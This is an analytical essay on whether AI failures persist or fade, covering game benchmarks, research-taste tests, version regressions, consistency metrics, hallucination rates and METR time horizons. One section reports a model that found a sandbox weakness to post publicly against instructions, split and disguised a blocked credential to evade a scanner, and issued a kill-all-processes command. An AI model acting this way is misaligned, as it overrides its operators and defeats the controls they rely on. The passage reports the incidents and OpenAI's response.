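Within months the result looked very different, but Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* shows that the test had changed too. In July Epoch stopped averaging the final games and began to count the better of the last two. In August it found that scores depended on how long a model's history could grow before compaction. With the shorter history, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. GPT-5.5's gain amounts to nearly three objectives, about as much as the original strategy guide had added.

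Comparing a July score with an autumn one would mix these changes with any progress. Epoch therefore added a measure that compares a model with itself:

learning score = best of two games after practice − best of two games without practice

Both halves use the same rules and scoring, so a change in the rules or scoring cannot be mistaken for learning. At the time of the July report, learning scores were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes Epoch's newest retest, in which Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

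The comparison with people is rough. Epoch's human figures come from 13 players, whom the benchmark's creators found through their own networks. Epoch measured their learning as the difference between their first two games and their last two, because a practised player can't become a beginner again. It notes that this could exaggerate how much people learned, since they knew their early games would not count.

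Better test conditions may explain part of the models' improvement. Generality Labs, which audited the July version for Epoch, thought the setup held the models back. It suggested warning them before each compaction and making them reorganise their notes. Epoch declined both suggestions because coping without such help is part of the ability it wants to measure. Newer models took better notes anyway, which makes it more likely that the models themselves improved.

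Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had achieved perfect scores in over half its attempts at the game by exploiting a single card, which let it bypass much of the damage control and travel. Earlier models had also played the card, but none had exploited it fully. Epoch responded by banning the card, though it acknowledged that the strategy was legitimate and that its best human player had used it too.

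Epoch has a fair reason for banning the best card in the game, because a test that can be won with one trick measures little about the rest of the game. But Epoch had complained in its July report that models did not explore enough strategies, and Astra's discovery of the card is good evidence against that. The discovery doesn't show that Astra learned through practice, since a model that spotted the card while reading the rules would get a perfect score and a learning score of zero. Even without the card, frontier models from Astra onwards have beaten the median human on average.

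Models improved equally fast at another game, Slay the Spire. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models that could barely beat this card game some months earlier now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting. They win at most 20% at the hardest, so whether the failure is gone depends on which setting the original claim was about.

### Judging research proposals

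The remaining failure is more recent, and no retest has reversed it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task that no program can check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final set kept only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Other researchers agreed with these judgements an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% that guessing would give.

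In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* reported a rerun with three newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Taken at face value, these results mean that frontier models got no better at judging research while they improved greatly at mathematics.

The test is too small to support that conclusion. A model that guesses will get 46 of 92 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.8. About 4% of the time, it will get 55 or more right, a score of roughly 60% or higher. If ten models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do this well is about one in three. So Fable 5's August score may have been partly luck, in which case a lower score for a newer model would not be a decline. A tester would need about 200 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of telling a model with a true accuracy of 60%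 from one that guesses. TASTE has only 92, and they are not fully independent because some proposals appear in several pairs.

The comparison with people is also flawed. Before discussing their answers, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* pointed out that the models had no such discussion, and the benchmark's author accepted that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

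Some evidence also points to a specific weakness. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. If so, better instructions might fix part of the problem. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

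### Why remembered failures mislead

Most of these failures did not last, but the proportion that models overcame is not a reliable guide to the next one, because the list favours failures that were later overcome. People retell the story of the $100 bet because it had a clear ending, whereas nobody has a reason to write again about a failure that simply continues.

The way researchers choose tests has a similar effect. Epoch wanted a game that AI systems would play badly at first but that nothing obviously prevented them from mastering. That makes sense for a test meant to detect progress, but it also means Epoch already thought the failure might be temporary. Fewer people would build a benchmark around a weakness with no obvious way forward, because it would be uninteresting.

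Luck can make a failure look temporary even when the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model gets each of 100 prompts right half the time, and a critic tries each prompt once and publishes the 50 or so failures. If somebody reruns those failed prompts on the same model, it will pass about 25 of them. Marcus and Davis guarded against this by putting their whole set of prompts online, including the successes, but readers mostly remember the few that the article printed.

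Some selection works in the other direction, because a critic who tries twenty prompts and finds that a new model passes them all has little to publish. Failures that disappeared quietly therefore never enter the record. Public debate can make AI look weaker than it is at any one moment and also make its weaknesses look more temporary than they are, though nobody knows how large either effect is.

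Publicity also gives a developer a commercial reason to fix a failure, which it can do by training the system on the published examples or on many others like them. This isn't necessarily cheating, because if practice on a million varied puzzles enables a system to solve new ones, the weakness is gone. But the speed of the repair is then weak evidence about weaknesses that nobody has publicised, which are likely to include any that affect a user's own unusual task.

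Predictions that a kind of system would fail at a task for many years have held up poorly when the task was short, easy to score and widely known. Apple's finding, based on puzzles, that systems struggle to carry out long procedures unaided has held up better. There is too little evidence to say whether such predictions hold up for tasks that require judgement no program can check.

### What an unbiased record would need

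To build a better record, an organisation could run a large, varied set of tasks on the best current system and draw 200 of its failures at random, so that nobody picks them for being interesting. Before any newer system appeared, the organisation would register each failure with its setup, the pass mark and the reason people gave for it. It would also fix the retest dates in advance, so that nobody could stop retesting when the results suited them.

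Every retest should include the old system. If a year later the new system passes 120 of the 200 tasks and the old one, on a second try, passes 30, those 30 passes come from luck or changes in the test, not from progress. The new system's real advantage is then 90 tasks, or 45 percentage points, rather than the 60 points its score alone would suggest.

The organisation would also need hidden variants, new tasks that require the same ability and that no developer has seen. If the new system passes 120 of the original tasks but only 80 of the variants, part of its success was specific to the originals. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* describes a recent study that shows how easily this happens. Language models rewrote the scaffolds that other models use to play ARC-AGI-3, and the new scaffolds raised scores on the games used in development.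 On games held back from that work, the average gain was 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 7.4, so there may have been no real gain.

Tasks that a system has passed belong in the schedule too. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gave agents a growing collection of tools, written skills and helper agents while the models' weights stayed the same. Some agents then failed tasks that they had solved with the smaller collection. Testers who dropped each task once a system passed it would not see these later failures.

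Retesting costs money. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold cost about $26,000, and Epoch has already halved the number of runs in its larger experiments and dropped the longest ones, partly to save money. A registry would have to keep paying to retest failures long after the public had lost interest in them.

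## Can a system grow more capable while its failures stay the same?

An accountant has 100 clients whose tax returns change little from year to year. Alder 3, a later model in the invented tax example, always gets the same 20 returns wrong, so the accountant does those by hand and lets the model file the other 80. Its successor, Alder 4, gets only 10 wrong, so it scores 90% regardless of which 10 they are. If they are all among the old 20, the arrangement still works, because the accountant already does those by hand. But if Alder 4 fails on 2 of the old 20 and 8 that Alder 3 got right, 8 wrong returns go out unchecked, where none did before.

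### Answers lost in an update

Researchers call it a negative flip when the old version of a model gets an item right and the new version gets it wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the rate of such losses as

negative flip rate = P(new version wrong | old version right)

The accountant's rate is 0 out of 80 if Alder 4 has only old failures, and 8 out of 80, or 10%, if it has eight new ones.

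Sheng and Lu studied five updates to small models whose weights anyone can download. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. Updates also introduced errors outside programming. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which was correct according to the answer key, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

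New versions of commercial models can also fail on cases that earlier versions got right. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used the same prompts to have successive models rate how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the ratings with people's. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human ratings more often than version 3.1 did, by 7 percentage points on one collection and 3 on another, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had judged correctly.

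Some updates made overall results worse. Between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, agreement with people on the 2019 collection fell from 56% to 36% under one prompt but rose from 39% to 45% under the other. A model that had become worse at judging relevance would probably have done worse under both, so the drop looks more like a mismatch between an old prompt and a new model. A user could fix this by rewriting the prompt, but would have to notice the drop first.

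Chance can make a failure seem to disappear or a regression seem to occur. If a model has a 0.9 chance of getting each item right, running it again will produce a negative flip rate of about 10%. Sheng and Lu avoided this by running their models at temperature zero, which made the answers reproducible. Yu and colleagues used the same setting, but hosted models can vary even then. When Yu's team ran the Gemini Flash models three times, the total scores hardly changed. But individual ratings can change in both directions and cancel out, so it is unclear how much of the 5.7% came from the update.

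Switching between companies can change the failures even more. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), four models each completed 43 of 61 programming tasks. Nine of each model's 18 failures were on tasks that every model in the study failed. A typical pair of the four shared only about three of the other nine. A customer who switched from one of these models to another would find that about six tasks that used to fail now succeeded and about six that used to succeed now failed, with no change in the score. Some of that difference may again be luck.

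### Once or every time

Repeating a task separates a failure that always happens from one that happens now and then. If a system completes a task with probability p, and its tries are independent, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as in the bet on pictures. It succeeds in all k tries with probability pᵏ. Researchers average these over all the tasks in a benchmark and call the results pass@k and pass^k. Two systems with the same average accuracy can have very different results:

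| System | One try | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 0.9 chance on every item | 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |
| Always passes 90% of items, never the other 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, for too often relying on a single run, which would hide this difference.

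In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% all 20 times. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in average accuracy, at 58.3%, but second in the share of tasks completed all 20 times, at 46.9%. If Astra's chance of success had been 58.3% on every task, its chance of completing a given task all 20 times would have been about 1 in 50,000. Most of its successes must therefore have come from tasks that it nearly always completes.

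The all-twenty figures are estimates that raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, and they are somewhat too high. GPT-5.2's estimate is 11.8%, but it succeeded every time on 44 tasks, or 8.7%. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed on all three tries rather than at least one. Consistency matters for longer work too, so researchers estimate the length of task a system can complete at 80% success as well as at 50%.

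### Easy questions, asked again

A system can also pass a question every time and then fail when somebody rewords it. Kelly and colleagues designed the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam* to test both kinds of consistency. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The exam's 544 questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

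The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, and they could solve every family of questions when given several tries. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get a whole family right on every try. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%.

A drop of this kind is unavoidable when more answers have to be right. But if 3% of answers were wrong at random, a model would pass 78% of families that required eight right answers and only 61% of those that required sixteen. The best models did better than that, which means that their errors cluster in particular families and that, to that extent, their remaining failures are stable.

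Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. That percentage depends partly on how many questions used pictures, but another test suggests a broad weakness. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual questions, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models tested that July, solved nine. The sets of questions the models solved overlapped only weakly. Chance could explain much of that because there were so few successes, but the weak overlap would also fit a common failure mode that doesn't make every model fail the same questions.

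When tracking progress, it matters whether a model has fewer kinds of failure or only fewer individual failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search for weaknesses that grouped each model's errors by type. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, the error rate fell from 75% to 29% and the number of groups fell from 16 to 5. Fewer errors tend to form fewer groups anyway, so the drop in groups is weaker evidence than it seems that whole kinds of failure have disappeared.

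Kelly and colleagues kept an original question in Humanity's First Exam only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. They also wanted each failure to be shocking. The exam is suited to showing how many of these weaknesses later models still have, and whether they fail every time. Because its questions were selected this way, it can't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

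### Consistency over two years of releases

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, from early 2024 to mid-2026. The Princeton researchers tested the models on GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

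The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and asked the agents how confident they were. The researchers calculated twelve measures of reliability from the results. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although accuracy had risen substantially.

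Some of the detailed results are more encouraging. Newer models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. Most models handled broken tools well, though many still had trouble with reworded instructions. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation across all models.

Consistency across the five runs improved little, but the formula needs care. If a system completes a task in a share p̂ of its runs, its score for that task is

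consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 when a system succeeds in all five runs and also when it fails in all five. It is 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. If an old model never completes a task and a new one completes it in three of five runs, the score falls from 1 to 0.04, though most users would prefer the new model. As models begin to complete harder tasks some of the time, these drops can hide real gains on the tasks they could already do.

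It may also explain why smaller models often scored as high as larger ones on consistency, or higher. This is compatible with McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer releases were mostly more consistent on tasks they could do. Newer models repeat their successes more dependably, but they also succeed some of the time on tasks that earlier models could not do at all.

The Princeton study used one scaffold for each benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results. The study provides strong evidence that accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring reliability, but weaker evidence about how slowly reliability improves outside these two benchmarks.

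### Systematic and variable errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models go wrong in the same way each time. The paper, from Anthropic's fellowship programme and its collaborators, uses a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. "Error-incoherence" is the paper's term for the share of the error that comes from variance.

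The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question, mainly from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, though accuracy was about the same in both.

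Larger Qwen3 models made less variable errors on easy questions and more variable errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's definition of incoherence doesn't match what people mean by the word. Under that definition, a model that is almost never wrong counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent.

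A little algebra supports the objection. Take one pass-or-fail test that a model passes with probability p, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 1 − p. The bias is also 1 − p, so bias² is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves

variance share = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a pass-or-fail test, the variance share equals the pass rate. A model that goes from never passing a hard test to passing it 40% of the time becomes 40% "incoherent", even though it has only improved. The paper's coding experiment combines many such tests. Its multiple-choice experiments use a different formula, in which switching between wrong options also counts as variance.

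One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, revised the accompanying blog post to clarify that the measure concerns the share of error due to variance, not the total error. He also apologised for parts of the post, which the team had written in haste.

The result about long reasoning also has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument can make only a few answers look plausible, while a long one can justify more. The pattern would then come from the questions and not the models. Either way, a user who reruns a long task may get a different mistake. This variation doesn't show whether a capable system would pursue a wrong goal, because a system could pursue one steadily by methods that vary from run to run.

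### Guessing

One failure mode that can survive large gains in knowledge is guessing when the answer is unknown. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures it with a test called AA-Omniscience, on which a model may decline to answer. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

An old model might get 40 of 100 questions right, give wrong answers to 30 and decline 30, while a new model gets 80 right, gives wrong answers to 10 and declines 10. The new model knows much more and gives two thirds fewer wrong answers, but it is just as likely to bluff when it doesn't know. Of the questions each model fails to get right, it answers half wrongly and declines the other half.

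The hallucination rate measures how prone a model is to hallucinate, which has little to do with how much it knows. At launch in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than the previous leader, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that hallucination rates remained high. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on a 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, at 1%.

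In autumn 2026, leading models had very different rates. Artificial Analysis's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% at maximum effort, and its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gives Claude Opus 5.5 50%. Two Gemini 4 models are at 4% on Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard, where the most accurate model is Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% of answers correct.

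Developers have a reason to tolerate guessing. Many benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which removes the incentive to guess when the guess is more likely to be wrong than right.

Other tests use the label "hallucination rate" for different measurements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours of publication. The tests behind the 59% and 2% figures are too different for a comparison to show that the rate fell or rose.

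### Failures that arrive with new ability

A stronger model can also fail in ways that a weaker one could not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, they saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed.

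In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the public internet, and then submitted its work on GitHub.

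Earlier models had not found a way out of the sandbox and had given up on the submission. They may already have been inclined to follow the wrong instruction, but their lack of persistence stopped them. They would have passed a test that only checks whether a model leaves its sandbox, and that result would have been little help in predicting how a more persistent successor would behave.

On another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while the program ran. Safety controls that examine one action at a time can miss this because each step may look harmless.

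OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI restored limited access.

OpenAI gives no rates, so it isn't clear whether the new model misbehaved more often overall. The company judged every action the monitor missed to be low severity. One was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. The incidents are still good evidence that a fixed set of tests becomes less complete as systems gain abilities, even if every test still works.

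### When a stable failure is easier to manage

Suppose an accountant handles 100 tax returns a year, and doing one by hand takes an hour while checking one takes 15 minutes. If a model always fails on the same 10 returns, the accountant can do those by hand in 10 hours, and no wrong return goes out. If a model fails on 5 unpredictable returns, checking all 100 takes 25 hours and redoing the bad ones takes another 5. Skipping the checks saves that time but sends out 5 wrong returns. The model that fails twice as often is therefore better if each wrong return takes more than two hours to put right.

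This only works if the accountant can recognise the difficult returns beforehand. An unnoticed stable failure is worse than a random one in at least one respect, because rerunning the model gives the same wrong answer and makes it look trustworthy. Studying recurring failures can help. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sorted 648 cases in which an agent failed a task on all three tries by cause. The most common, at 21.9%, was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. Software could check whether an agent had opened the relevant file before accepting its work.

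Unpredictable failures have a different remedy, which is to run the system several times and take the majority answer. If a model gets each return wrong 5% of the time and its errors are independent, at least two of three attempts will be wrong only 0.7% of the time, so this would prevent most mistakes. It would not help a model that fails on the same returns every time.

Hägele and colleagues demonstrated the difference between variance and bias by averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. They point out that averaging is often impractical for agents, because a system can't send a payment three times and keep the majority result.

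Rabanser and colleagues take their view from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That preference is strongest where a system's actions are hard to undo.

Stable failures have a drawback that the accountant's calculation doesn't include. They affect the same people each time, such as clients with foreign income. If many firms use one model, they can all make the same mistake in the same week, whereas random errors would be spread across clients and firms.

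Known failures are most likely to stop being a good guide when a model is updated. Before switching, the accountant could run Alder 3 and Alder 4 several times each on last year's returns, and keep using Alder 3 for any that it gets right and Alder 4 reliably gets wrong. Sheng and Lu tested an automatic version of this, which sends risky items back to the old model. They found no single warning sign that worked best for every task and update, and some of the useful signs require access to a model's internal workings. If the model is hosted, this approach also works only until the developer withdraws the old version.

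## How does the time-horizon method track the frontier?

The accountant can compare Alder 3 with Alder 4 by testing both on last year's returns. Those returns wouldn't work for comparing either model with one from 2019, which would fail them all, or with a much later one that passed them all. Comparing models that far apart requires tasks ranging from filling in a single box on a form to preparing a company's full accounts, and a way to rank those tasks by difficulty.

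METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, orders tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has an estimated 50% chance of success. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

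### From human hours to a trend line

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, a model picks out the shell script from a list of four files, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score each one.

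METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and timed them. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If two people take one hour and four hours, the human time is two hours rather than two and a half. The original paper drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR's researchers estimated the time for the 21 tasks that had no human timings.

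METR then puts a model in a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six to eight times on each task in the suite. It scores each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with continuous scores, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

Next comes a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

- t is the human time for the task.
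- h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half.
- β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β).
- σ is the logistic function.

This is the capability formula σ(a(θ − b)) from mental testing, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. Test designers usually infer a question's difficulty from which test-takers get it right. METR instead bases difficulty on how long people take to complete a task, so its results are in minutes and hours.

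Suppose a model has h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. The length at which the model succeeds with some other probability p is

t = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

For p = 0.8, this gives about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

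The formula would also give this model a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, but METR does not publish such figures. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, explains why in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR. Measuring 99% reliability would take around 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

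The last step is to plot the horizons of frontier models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and fit a straight line. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double along that line. In the original paper it was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

The frontier on this chart is the best model METR has measured. An evaluation takes at least a week or two, and METR skips some releases. In August 2026, its public page still listed no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

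### What a two-hour horizon means

The time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a human. People often mistake it for how long an AI can work by itself, a reading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. The same agent might run for a whole day on something harder and make no progress.

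Under METR's definition, repeating a task does not make it longer. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could come from a model that always completes the same half of them or from one that completes each task half the time. In practice, models fall in between. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same tendency across 26 models. If each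 run were an independent draw from METR's curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. So a model given a task right at its horizon will more often than not get the same result on every rerun.

The people whose completion times set the task lengths were also new to the work. Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of repairs to METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the staff's times would have predicted. At those ratios, an experienced employee would finish a "two-hour task" in about 7 to 24 minutes.

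The figure is for software tasks. Kwa reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models interpret images poorly.

### One trend, several doubling times

METR replaced its task suite in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different software for running the agents.

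The headline doubling time went from about seven months to about 4.3. Much of that change has nothing to do with the new tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In either column, the doubling time falls by about half when the line starts in 2024 instead of 2019, because horizons have grown faster in recent years. The suites can't differ much in the first row, since METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both. In the second row, the new suite shortens the doubling time by about a fifth. The drop from "seven months" to "4.3 months" doesn't measure how much progress sped up during 2025, because the two figures use different start dates and different suites.

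The new task suite made the trend line steeper because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in their spread of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall but accepts that the suite measures something slightly different.

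Changing the software mattered less. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes under the new system, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Only o3's drop was statistically significant at the level of individual task scores, which suggests that the older scaffold suited o3 better.

An independent reanalysis by Jonas Moss, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, supports the 4.3-month figure for the new suite. Moss fitted a Bayesian model that infers each task's difficulty as well as each AI model's ability. Assuming steady exponential growth, it gave a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Moss also found that four trend shapes fitted the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

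On November 20, 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It introduced a new set of tasks, TH2, some of them far longer than any in the earlier suite. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. METR also tried models on work that requires judgement, where they did much worse (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

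The November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time is good evidence that the fast trend continued through 2026, but weak evidence that it accelerated from January's 4.3 months. The November figure is about 110 days, which falls within the January estimate's 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. It is also only about 21 days shorter than the January figure, and the last change of suite alone moved the estimate by 34 days.

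### Near the top of the suite

A time horizon is most trustworthy when the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than it. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026, passed most of the tasks in the suite. In March, METR found that its fitting procedure had wrongly penalised steep curves, making every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, this overstated the task length at which they succeed 50% of the time. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and put Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes.

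*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. METR computes its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random sets of tasks from the suite and refitting the curve to each. When a set leaves out the hardest tasks, the model passes nearly everything, and the curve reaches 50% only at a task length beyond the data. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of any task Opus 4.6 attempted.

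The evidence that Opus 4.6 could do long tasks was stronger than the interval suggests. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that the suite had 19 tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. But METR could not say how much better it was than a model that solved, for example, 12.

In May 2026 METR estimated a still longer horizon, 16 hours or more, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. If METR had used only those five tasks and β were 0.6, solving three instead of two would multiply the estimated horizon by about 2.5.

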